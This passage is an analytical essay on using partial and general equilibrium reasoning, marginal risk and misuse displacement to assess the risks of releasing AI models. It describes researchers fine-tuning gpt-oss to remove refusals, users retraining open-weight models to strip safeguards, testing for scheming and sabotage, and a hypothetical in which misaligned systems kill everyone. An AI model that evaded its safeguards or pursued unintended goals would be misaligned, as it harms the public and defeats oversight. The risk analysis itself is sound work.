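# Partial and general equilibrium reasoning in assessing the risks of deploying an AI system

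## What partial and general equilibrium mean when an AI model is released

Economists use partial-equilibrium and general-equilibrium analysis to work out the effects of a change, such as a new tax or a new technology. A partial-equilibrium analysis lets one market or one group of people adjust to the change and assumes everyone else behaves as before. A general-equilibrium analysis lets all the relevant markets or groups adjust, including to one another's adjustments. Their results can differ in size, and occasionally in sign.

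A developer deciding whether to release a powerful AI model faces the same two questions. A model that helps criminals break into computers may also help the owners of those computers find the security flaws first. Testing before release can show what the model can do, but the harm over the next year also depends on what attackers, defenders, rival developers and ordinary users do once they have it or know that others have it.

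### A subsidy before and after prices adjust

Suppose a government gives every college student $500 more towards tuition. If nobody changes plans, the only effect is that each student's bill falls by $500. But the money will also lead more people to enrol, and an economist can estimate how many from what graduates earn today. Those extra students will eventually graduate and compete for the same jobs, so graduates will earn less than they do today. People who expect this drop in earnings have less reason to enrol.

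In *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998), Heckman, Lochner and Taber simulated a $500 subsidy, funded by a proportional tax, in a model of the mid-1980s US economy. College attendance rose by 5.3 percent when wages were held fixed, but by 0.46 percent when wages could adjust.

The larger figure, which assumes fixed wages, would be a fair estimate if only a few hundred students received the $500, because their choices could not move the national wage. Heckman and colleagues objected to applying it to a policy for the whole country. In their simulation of a much larger subsidy of $5,000, about 2.5 percent of people went to college who otherwise would not have, while 0.3 percent gave up on college, which a fixed-wage analysis rules out. When the simulated students failed to anticipate the fall in graduate wages, short-run enrolment was much closer to the fixed-wage figure.

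General equilibrium adjustments can amplify an effect as well as shrink it. Acemoglu (2010), in *Theory, General Equilibrium and Political Economy in Development Economics*, separates several channels. Changes in prices, and in which firms or workers make up the market, tend to offset the initial effect and can reverse it. Changes in technology can offset or amplify it. For example, the supply of college-educated workers in the United States grew quickly from the late 1960s, which should have lowered their wage advantage had technology not changed. Their advantage instead rose sharply from the late 1970s, and Acemoglu argues that this happened because technology responded to the abundance of skilled workers. He adds that large interventions provoke political responses, which estimates from small interventions leave out.

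### Three levels of assessment for an AI model

Writers on AI have borrowed this vocabulary and use it loosely. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, used "general equilibrium effects" for cases in which a system pushes back when pushed in one direction, sometimes less strongly and sometimes more strongly. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* describes "thermostatic effects", in which a rise in cyberattacks leads victims and software vendors to tighten security, which makes later attacks harder. The newsletter Slow Boring's criticism of "partial equilibrium thinking" about data-centre construction and American growth is closer to the economist's sense.

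For a model release, general equilibrium means that actors across a whole ecosystem respond strategically. It requires neither prices that clear every market nor behavior that eventually stabilizes. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes equilibrium in such settings as a moving target.

An isolated assessment is the AI counterpart of looking only at the student's bill. It examines a model's capabilities and safeguards and takes everyone else's behaviour as given. Developers rely on three main methods:

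- A capability evaluation sets the model tasks and scores the results. An evaluator might ask it to find a flaw in a piece of software and write code that exploits the flaw. The software stays as it is while the model works, and no defender patches it halfway through.
- Red-teaming puts people, or other AI systems, in the role of an adversary who tries to make the model do what its safeguards should prevent. The testers do adapt, within the exercise. The number of real adversaries, and what else they might turn to, lies outside it.
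- A human uplift study gives some participants the model and others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compares how well the two groups do at a task that bears on some harm. The comparison takes as given how many people would attempt the task in the world outside, and what anyone would do to stop them.

An open-weight model complicates the second method because anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. A user can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so a red team that tests only the published version may not have tested the version an attacker would use.

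The uplift study has the same structure as a drug trial. Heckman and colleagues pointed out that economists had modelled their programme evaluations on drug trials and adopted the assumption that treating one person does not affect anyone else. That is a reasonable approximation for many drugs, but it is doubtful for a model that millions of people can use. The control group is supposed to represent the world without the model, but after a release even people who never use it may face more attacks or run better-patched software. Effects on people who did not receive or use what is being studied are called spillovers.

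An isolated assessment remains isolated even if it includes more tests or harder ones. Trivedi and colleagues call an evaluation static if the test situations do not depend on the system under test, however many situations there are. In a dynamic evaluation, the other parties change their strategies in response to what the system does. They note that tests for dangerous capabilities sometimes include other parties, but those parties typically follow a script. They know of no existing method that meets all their requirements for a dynamic evaluation.

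A partial-equilibrium assessment considers how one group responds. Anthropic relied on such a response when it released Mythos, an AI model that can find and exploit undiscovered software flaws. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts that the company at first gave access only to a fixed set of critical infrastructure companies, so that they could find and patch their own weaknesses. The benefit of that plan comes entirely from what defenders do with the model, which capability scores don't measure. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on work that considers a different group. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled how firms racing towards artificial general intelligence respond to one another, rather than how criminals or network defenders respond.

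A general-equilibrium assessment considers how attackers, defenders, competitors and users all respond to the release and to each other. Some arguments about AI depend on these responses even when nobody has modeled them. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that its argument about misuse depends on the offense-defense balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders at given levels of investment or capability. Because the balance compares the two sides, a study of attackers alone cannot establish it.

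One formal attempt is *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which treats a release as a game with a fixed order of moves. The AI developer first commits to a release window, then an attacker and a defender who use the same model respond. The game runs for 48 rounds and allows at most three software vulnerabilities at a time to keep the calculation manageable. Nobody can directly observe how much a model speeds up each step of an attack or a repair, so a panel of language models estimates those rates from benchmark results. *The Oracle's Gambit* therefore still depends on isolated evaluations, and an error in reading the benchmarks will carry into the equilibrium. The game as described covers much more than one group's response but not everyone's, since it has no rival developer who might publish a similar model halfway through the window.

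Any workable analysis has to leave out some responses. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the number of possible combinations of behaviour grows too fast to model in full, and that the usual remedy, treating the other parties as a fixed part of the environment, repeats the original mistake of assuming they won't respond. They add that a new system at full scale creates situations with no precedent in the data. An assessor can still state which groups an analysis allows to respond and which it holds fixed.

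### Splitting the change in harm

The levels fit together in one formula:

> total change in harm = direct effect + the sum, over groups, of (effect of that group's behaviour on harm) × (change in its behaviour caused by the release)

The direct effect is the change in harm that the model causes if everyone behaves as before. An isolated assessment estimates this term, or at least provides the main input for estimating it. A partial-equilibrium assessment adds the product for one group. A general-equilibrium assessment adds the products for all groups, and each group's change in behaviour must include its reaction to the others.

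The formula is the chain rule from calculus. Trivedi and colleagues use it for a slightly different quantity, the performance of an AI system after deployment. Their first term is the gain from improving the system while other parties' strategies stay fixed, and their second adds up the effects of those parties' adaptations. They assume that every adaptation hurts the system's performance. If the adaptations are also strong enough, further improvement on historical data makes the deployed system perform worse, which they call the self-undermining property. The proof holds under that assumption, but the assumption does not carry over to harm from a release, because some adaptations, such as more attacks, increase harm while others, such as better patching, reduce it. The algebra alone therefore doesn't show whether total harm rises or falls.

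The second term can matter even when the first is zero. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) studies simulated bargaining, negotiation and persuasion between two parties, Alice and Bob, who choose among language models to act for them. A regulator picks the market rules, aiming at fairness or efficiency. In some cases, releasing a new model changes which rules the regulator picks, making one party better off and the other worse off, even though neither uses the new model in the resulting equilibrium. Across more than 50,000 simulated releases, changes in the outcome or in the regulator's choice were common. A simulated regulator reacts more neatly than a real one, so this frequency is weak evidence of how often such changes would occur in actual markets. But measuring how much people use a model would miss any effect that comes from its availability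 alone.

A better model also does not guarantee a better result when several developers compete for users. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023) gives a theoretical case in which the lowest achievable prediction error falls but users as a whole end up worse off, because competing providers choose their predictors in response to one another.

The hardest part of the formula to establish is "caused by the release". Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI releasing its own, gpt-oss. Some of the harm from those models belongs in the sum if OpenAI's release brought them forward, but none does if they would have been released anyway. The order of events doesn't show whether OpenAI's release had that effect, so an assessor has to estimate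 what would have happened without it. The marginal risk of the release is the difference in expected harm between the actual world and that counterfactual one.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the yearly harm from one kind of cyberattack equals the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage from each success. Before the release, there are 1,000 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the yearly harm is $50 million. If nobody changes what they do, the new model raises the success rate to 8 percent. Attackers might respond to the better odds by raising their attempts to 1,400. Defenders might use the same model to find and fix flaws, with modest or strong results.

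| Who responds | Attempts | Success rate | Harm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1,000 | 5% | $50m | – |
| Nobody (isolated) | 1,000 | 8% | $80m | +$30m |
| Attackers only (partial) | 1,400 | 8% | $112m | +$62m |
| Defenders only, strongly (partial) | 1,000 | 3% | $30m | −$20m |
| Both, modest defence | 1,400 | 5.5% | $77m | +$27m |
| Both, strong defence | 1,400 | 3% | $42m | −$8m |

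The isolated test is accurate in every row, since the model does raise the success rate to 8 percent against defenders who do not adapt. Yet harm after the release could be $77 million or $42 million, either above or below the starting point of $50 million. With 1,400 attempts, harm falls below $50 million only if defenders bring the success rate under about 3.6 percent. Whether they can depends on patching, budgets and staff, which the model's test scores do not measure.

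A partial-equilibrium assessment can also mislead. Including only the attackers' response moves the estimate to $112 million. The isolated figure was closer to one of the final answers than this estimate is to either. Including only the defenders' response, in the strong case, gives $30 million, which is too optimistic. An assessor who studies only the group that is easiest to study may therefore end up with a worse estimate than one who studies no group's response.

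The formula reproduces the table, but when the changes are large, the share of the harm that an analyst assigns to attackers depends on the order of counting. In the modest case the direct effect is $30 million. If the analyst counts attackers first, their 400 extra attempts succeed 8 percent of the time and add $32 million. Defenders then cut the success rate by 2.5 percentage points across 1,400 attempts, which subtracts $35 million. If the analyst counts defenders first, their cut applies to only 1,000 attempts and subtracts $25 million, and the extra attempts then succeed 5.5 percent of the time and add $22 million. The total is $27 million in either order, and for small changes the order makes almost no difference to the shares.

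Attackers increased their attempts to 1,400 because 8 percent would succeed, so that number may also change if defenders push the success rate down to 3 percent. Some attackers may lose interest, or they may try more often to make up for the failures. For these two groups, each of the last two rows is a general-equilibrium result only if attackers would choose 1,400 attempts at that row's success rate, and defenders facing 1,400 attempts would choose the level of effort that produces that rate. An analyst who estimates each response separately and multiplies the results has not checked this. Users and competitors, whom the example leaves out, would each add a term.

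### The Lucas critique

In practice an analyst would estimate the response of attackers or defenders from past data, and economists have a standard warning about doing this. In the 1970s large statistical models of the economy predicted next period's conditions from current conditions, government policy, random shocks and parameters estimated from history. To compare policies, economists fed each one into the same equations. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that the parameters summarise the decisions of people who look ahead, and that these people will decide differently under a different policy, so the equations can change with the policy they are meant to evaluate. His main target was the models' implication that a country could have permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas granted that the models forecast well in the short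 term, but denied that this was evidence about what would happen under a policy nobody had tried.

The release of a powerful model can change behaviour in the same way, and correcting for this takes more than a better equation. Acemoglu describes a researcher who measures how years of schooling vary with their cost and predicts that a subsidy will raise them. If the number of school places is fixed and people with low costs get more of them, the old data will show a relation between cost and schooling, but a general subsidy will leave total schooling unchanged. A formal theory of individual choice yields the same wrong prediction unless it includes the limit on places. Data on how quickly defenders fixed flaws when human researchers reported them a few at a time could mislead in a similar way if a new model produces thousands of reports and the people who test patches have no extra time.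 *The Oracle's Gambit* places the tightest constraint around this stage, since generating and testing patches have the most influence on whether attacks succeed of the capabilities it considers.

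## Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

However many groups an assessor allows to respond, the marginal risk of a release has a definite size only once the assessor has stated the comparison world:

> marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm in a stated comparison world without it

Absolute risk is the expected harm a system poses after its safeguards, whatever other systems exist, so assessing it doesn't require a comparison with a world without the release. It is harder to estimate than marginal risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that catastrophes are rare and the evidence about them is thin, whereas an assessor can often compare two models without knowing either absolute probability. But "without the release" doesn't specify what people would use instead, and the estimate of marginal risk depends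 heavily on that.

Suppose, using an invented figure, that one kind of fraud will cost $60 million over the next year if a developer releases an open-weight model today.

| Comparison world | Harm over the year | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI models and no web search | $20m | +$40m |
| Web search, but no AI models | $35m | +$25m |
| Web search and existing closed models | $48m | +$12m |
| All of these and existing open-weight models | $55m | +$5m |
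| The same, and a rival releases an equivalent model in three months | $58.75m | +$1.25m |

In the last row, harm is $55 million a year for three months and $60 million a year for the remaining nine. The second row is the right comparison for judging how much worse AI has made fraud overall. The fourth shows how much harm the developer could prevent by withholding the model, provided no rival is about to publish a similar one.

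The last row also depends on the assumption that a second equivalent model adds nothing to the harm from the first. Williams and colleagues list conditions for this to hold for misuse. Criminals must know that the rival's model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold. Accidents are a separate problem, because chatbots that give bad medical advice harm more people if more people use them.

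Developers can also make other comparisons, such as with human performance on the same task or with their own previous model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they choose inconsistently. The choice can determine whether a developer assesses a risk at all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) as especially valuable for risks where a new model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools.

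A marginal estimate can still be partial. In the invented cyberattack example above, the marginal risk of a single release ranged from −$20 million to +$62 million against the same comparison world, depending on who responded and how strongly. Responses matter in the comparison world too, because attackers, defenders and rivals would also change their behaviour if the developer withheld the model. In practice, many assessors compare a new model's test scores with an existing model's, which holds everyone's behaviour fixed in both worlds.

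### The six steps of Kapoor and Bommasani

The current use of the term in AI policy goes back largely to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about open-weight models, and defined marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They adapted their method for assessing it from threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

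1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Establish the existing risk without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, criminal law, or bounties for people who report software flaws.
4. Look for evidence of what open-weight models add to that risk, given those defences.
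5. Judge how easily society could defend against the addition, including with defences that do not exist yet.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. In the first case, attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks, and defenders could use the new models to search their own code. Kapoor and colleagues also knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this work with open-weight models. In the second case, Photoshop had long made such images possible, but anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and after that people with no skill can use it. Because many of these models run on a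 phone or a laptop, Kapoor and colleagues saw little hope of stopping their spread, and more hope in acting against the distribution of the images and of models tailored to make them.

They also scored seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The fourth step was the weakest.

| Type of misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | What the study left out |
|---|---|---|
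| Spear-phishing | None | How open models would get past existing email protections |
| Malware | None | Comparison with closed models or information online |
| Disinformation | None | The cost of distributing text, which probably exceeds the cost of writing it |
| Biological weapons | None | Comparison with information available online |
| Voice-cloning scams | Some | Most of the comparison with closed models and other tools |
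| Non-consensual sexual images | Some | Comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Nothing required by the six steps |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded only that the six studies did not by themselves establish an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong. A study that never made the comparison is also no evidence that the marginal risk is low.

The fifth step goes beyond an isolated assessment because it requires a forecast of how defenders will respond. But no step covers rival developers, and a change in the number of attackers would enter only as one of the assumptions in the sixth. Kapoor and colleagues say the method is incomplete as a basis for release decisions because it does not weigh risks against benefits or consider the downsides of not releasing, and it cannot address risks nobody has thought of.

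### Three conditions in the NTIA report

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report to the President on open-weight models. The report counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater for large AI models than for smaller ones or for other technology, and greater for future open-weight models than for those already available.

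These conditions suit the question the agency had to answer, which was whether open-weight models need rules of their own. If a closed and an open-weight model are equally dangerous, the danger is no reason to restrict only the open one. The conditions suit a developer's decision less well, because they leave out any danger that all models share. NTIA recognized this problem and added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

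The report concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor, among other things, the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's arrival in leading closed models and its arrival in open-weight ones. NTIA also conceded that, because researchers mostly study models that are already public, proof that a capability is too dangerous to release might come only after a model with that capability has been released.

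The baseline in the third condition moves, because each release becomes part of the world against which the next is compared. The baseline in the second also moves, but more slowly. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered any uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons over what was on the internet. A year later OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology.

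### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the company asked before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. The first was whether an adversary could train the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. The second question is purely marginal. The first concerns an absolute level of capability, but the definition of that level includes a comparison, because a High model in biology is one that gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating a known biological threat.

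Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, answered by modifying gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without loss of ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted deliberate errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text.

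The biology training had a clear effect. The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, and it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 with web access on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and on the remaining test it led by one point. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the version of gpt-oss without the extra training or web access.

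The cybersecurity training achieved little. Every model scored zero in the emulated computer networks unless it received hints, and gpt-oss mostly failed for general reasons such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level challenges. That may be practical for an attacker searching open-source code in private, but it would probably deter anyone who wanted to stay hidden on a live system.

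OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High capability, and Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small. They gave only gpt-oss the malicious training, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with other models and, if anything, overestimated what gpt-oss added. This flaw strengthens their conclusion that the marginal risk was small. The models available for comparison also changed while they worked, and two of them, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out too late for the SecureBio tests.

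However, the study measured a difference in test scores. To turn a five-point lead in biology into expected harm, an assessor would need to know how many people would attempt an attack, how many of those could pay for the training, and where they would otherwise fail. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only scores, and that a model might also add risk by being easier to run or modify. They add that developers of open-weight models should also consider absolute risk, since a series of releases could raise capabilities to a dangerous level without any single release making a clear jump.

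### Inkling and the readiness of the ecosystem

A year later, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines assessed whether its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, were safe and whether the ecosystem was ready. The company uses "readiness" to mean layers of defence, such as organisations that patch early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers who build defensive tools with AI. If these defences improve, a model that is too dangerous to release today could become safe enough to release later without being changed.

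The second question brings other people's responses into the decision, and the company had a recent reason to ask it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Kapoor and colleagues had based their low estimate of the risk from flaw-finding on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the offense-defense balance. Thinking Machines considers the effect of open weights on that balance uncertain.

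For Inkling itself, the company relied on three kinds of test:

- Its own evaluations covered dangerous technical fields, a broad range of misuse, and harmful requests paired with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Both models scored in line with other open-weight models.
- Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI, for example, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.
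- A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the worst the model could do, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the model's handling of images and audio, or the ease of adapting it, would make existing capabilities easier to misuse, because it did not think it was enough that Inkling failed to advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities. This partly addresses the gap that Wallace and colleagues acknowledged in their own study, but all three tests still examine the model. The company says that its decision depended mainly on the comparison with existing open-weight models, so the question about the ecosystem mattered less for Inkling than it might for a more capable model.

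Both companies compared their model with the open-weight models available at the time. Inkling could match the open-weight models of July 2026 and still be considerably more dangerous than any model gpt-oss was compared with in August 2025, and comparing Inkling only with its contemporaries would not reveal this.

### Small steps and many developers

Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5 percent to existing risk. Twenty releases that each add exactly 5 percent multiply the risk by 1.05 to the power of 20, or about 2.65. All twenty pass, because each is compared with the level of risk after the previous release. The rule also favors splitting a large increase into smaller ones. A single release that added 34 percent would fail, but a developer could reach about the same level with six releases that each add 5 percent.

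Risk accumulates faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each add 1 percent a month, total risk grows by about 10.5 percent a month and more than triples in a year, though no single increase exceeds 1 percent. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* uses the same image. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also warns that each model may appear safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

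The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the increases compound and that nothing reduces the risk between releases. If defenders cut the risk by 5 percent after each of the twenty releases, it ends about 5 percent below where it began. If each new model only replaces the last as the tool criminals use, the later ones may add almost no risk. The ratchet shows that a rule about increments puts no limit on the total, but it is not a forecast. An assessor who applies only that rule will not find out whether defenders are keeping up.

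### When any one developer could cause the catastrophe

When risks are small and independent, a frontier developer generally can't use marginal reasoning to excuse much of the risk it creates. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so each should account for a substantial share of the danger. If three developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 2.97 percent, and removing one of them lowers it to 1.99 percent, a cut of about a third.

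It fails when the risks are large. Suppose each developer has an independent 80 percent chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Suppose any such system has a 90 percent chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and that a misaligned one would kill everyone. Suppose also that the first system this powerful determines the outcome, because a well-aligned one would stop dangerous successors.

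| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points to a risk of nearly 90 percent. The harm is overdetermined, meaning that if this company did not cause it, another probably would. These figures depend on the assumption about the first system. If each dangerous system were instead an independent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be 92.2 percent with two developers and 97.8 percent with three, so the third would add about twice as much. If the developers all relied on one alignment method that either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the figures would again match those in the table.

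So a company that reports a small marginal risk in this situation may be telling the truth. But all three companies can report the same 2.88 points, which add up to only 8.64 of the 89.28 points of total risk. Each company holds the other two fixed, so this is a partial-equilibrium calculation in the sense used above. It is the right calculation for a company whose choice has no influence on its rivals. If one company's restraint would lead another to hold back, or if all three could reach an agreement, the relevant comparison is with a world that has fewer developers. With no developers, the full 89.28 points disappear. The partial-equilibrium calculation also leaves out the possibility that a third competitor makes the other two rush.

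Responsibility is a separate question from prediction, and the law sometimes holds a company liable for harm that would have happened without it. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. They also suggest that an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator that it may relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. They find similar reasoning in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus that others already handle may seem to add little risk, but those laboratories operate under strict regulation.

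### Fixed baselines and risk budgets

The most direct remedy for the ratchet is to hold the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. After the twentieth release in the example, risk is 165 percent above the pre-AI baseline but 5 percent above the post-AI one. According to the paper, developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they mean. It recommends that developers specify the baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

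A fixed baseline has its own defect, which grows with time. Withholding a new model does not restore the conditions of 2023. If an equally dangerous model is already free to download, the new one would fail a comparison with the pre-AI baseline, even though withholding it might prevent very little harm. The baseline also gets harder to test against, since search engines now return AI-written answers and a control group with "only web search" may be using AI. A developer can report both figures, since the fixed comparison measures how far risk has risen and the moving one estimates what withholding this model would achieve. Williams and colleagues count at least six companies, including Anthropic, whose policies refer to competitors' models, and for those companies the two figures could come to differ greatly.

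Reporting both still does not limit risk, but a cumulative risk budget would. It sets a maximum increase over a fixed baseline, and every release uses up part of it. With a budget of 50 percent, eight releases that each raise risk by 5 percent would fit, compounding to about 48 percent, and a ninth would exceed it. If defences improved enough to lower measured risk, more releases would fit.

Overdetermined harm makes such a budget hard to divide. In the example with three developers, assigning each the amount it adds on arrival gives 72, 14.4 and 2.88 points. These sum to the total, but most of it falls on the first company. Assigning each the amount that would be removed if it alone withdrew gives 2.88 points apiece and leaves more than 80 points unassigned. Averaging what each company adds over every possible order of arrival gives the Shapley value, which is 29.76 points each. That seems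 fairer, but it no longer measures what any single company could prevent by stopping.

A budget also depends on estimates of total risk, which developers turned to marginal comparisons to avoid making. Fixed limits on outcomes or capabilities are a cruder substitute. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written at the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adopt "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. They want developers of open-weight models to act at lower levels of measured capability than developers of closed ones, because nobody can recall the weights or restore a safeguard that a user has removed. For the same reason, an open-weight release that used more of a budget than expected could not be undone, and less of the budget would be left for later releases.

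## Whether blocked misuse moves to other tools

When a developer refuses a dangerous request or bans the person who made it, it stops that misuse of its own model. The person might give up, or they might switch to another model, do the same thing by hand, or pick an easier victim. Criminologists call these switches displacement. The invented fraud figures above depended on displacement, since the marginal risk of a release fell with every alternative that criminals already had.

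Misuse can move to another tool, target, place or time. An attacker who waits six months until an equally capable model is free to download moves the attack in time. The opposite of this displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which a restriction also reduces harm that it does not directly cover. Burglars who hear about new alarms on one street may also avoid the next street. Similarly, someone banned by one developer might worry that other developers are watching and stop altogether.

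### The share of harm that a restriction prevents

A short formula gives the effect of a restriction once misusers have responded to it:

> share of harm prevented = 1 − s × q

Here *s* is the share of misusers who switch to a substitute, and *q* is the harm they do with it relative to the harm they did with the original. Suppose a developer blocks everyone who uses its model for a certain kind of fraud. If 70 percent of them switch and each then does 60 percent as much harm, 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of the original harm continues. The restriction prevents 58 percent of the harm, but an isolated assessment, which ignores switching, would put the reduction at 100 percent.

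The value of *q* depends on how often the substitute works, how much damage each success does, and how many attempts the misuser makes. A less capable tool can therefore have a high *q* if it is cheap enough for the misuser to make far more attempts.

| Relative harm with the substitute (q) | 20% switch | 70% switch | Everyone switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | 79% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 58% | 40% |
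| 0.9 | 82% | 37% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 70% | −5% | −50% |

The negative entries are cases in which the restriction increases harm, which happens when *s* × *q* is greater than 1. Because *s* cannot exceed 1, the substitute has to be more harmful than the original, and the fewer people switch, the more harmful it has to be. If 70 percent switch, harm rises only if *q* is above about 1.43.

If a few misusers do most of the damage, *s* has to be a share of the harm, not of the people. Suppose 80 amateurs each cause $10,000 of harm a year and 20 professionals each cause $160,000. The developer blocks them all, the amateurs give up, and the professionals switch to another tool and do 60 percent as much harm as before. The professionals had caused 80 percent of the harm, so the restriction prevented 52 percent of it. Setting *s* to their share of the people, 20 percent, would give 88 percent instead.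 A developer that counts banned accounts could easily make this mistake.

The formula also assumes that the restriction blocks all harmful use. If a safeguard catches only 90 percent of it, an assessor has to multiply the result by 0.9, which lowers it from 58 percent to about 52 percent.

This partial-equilibrium calculation leaves out diffusion of benefits, which would raise the share prevented, and any response by the substitute's suppliers.

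### Crimes that mostly did not move

Police and criminologists have argued for decades about whether locks, lighting and cameras just move crime elsewhere. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make a particular crime harder or riskier to commit in a particular setting. Across 574 observations that could have revealed either effect, they found displacement in 26 percent and diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond the intervention's target, in 27 percent. When crime did move, less moved, on average, than was prevented.

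The 26 percent is a share of observations, not an estimate of *s*. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, which describes the review's method, two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. An observation therefore counted once, whether a handful of crimes moved or most of them did. The Center advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. About half of the more than 200 available evaluations contained nothing on either effect.

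Evaluators also look for displaced crime where they expect to find it, usually in nearby streets, so they could miss a burglar who takes up fraud or drives to another city. Later reviews of projects covering larger areas also found little displacement. This makes it less likely that crime had moved just outside the areas evaluators checked, but it does not rule out a switch to a different kind of crime.

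So the crimes blocked in these projects did not always reappear elsewhere, contrary to common belief, probably because many of them depended on an easy opportunity. Someone who tries car doors in a car park may not want a car badly enough to search for another car park.

### A more dangerous substitute

A change to OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, had a very different result. The pill released a large dose of an opioid over 12 hours, but people who misused it could crush it and get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, switched to shipping a version that was hard to crush. The new version still worked for patients who swallowed it as prescribed, so it resembled an AI safeguard that blocks misuse without affecting ordinary use.

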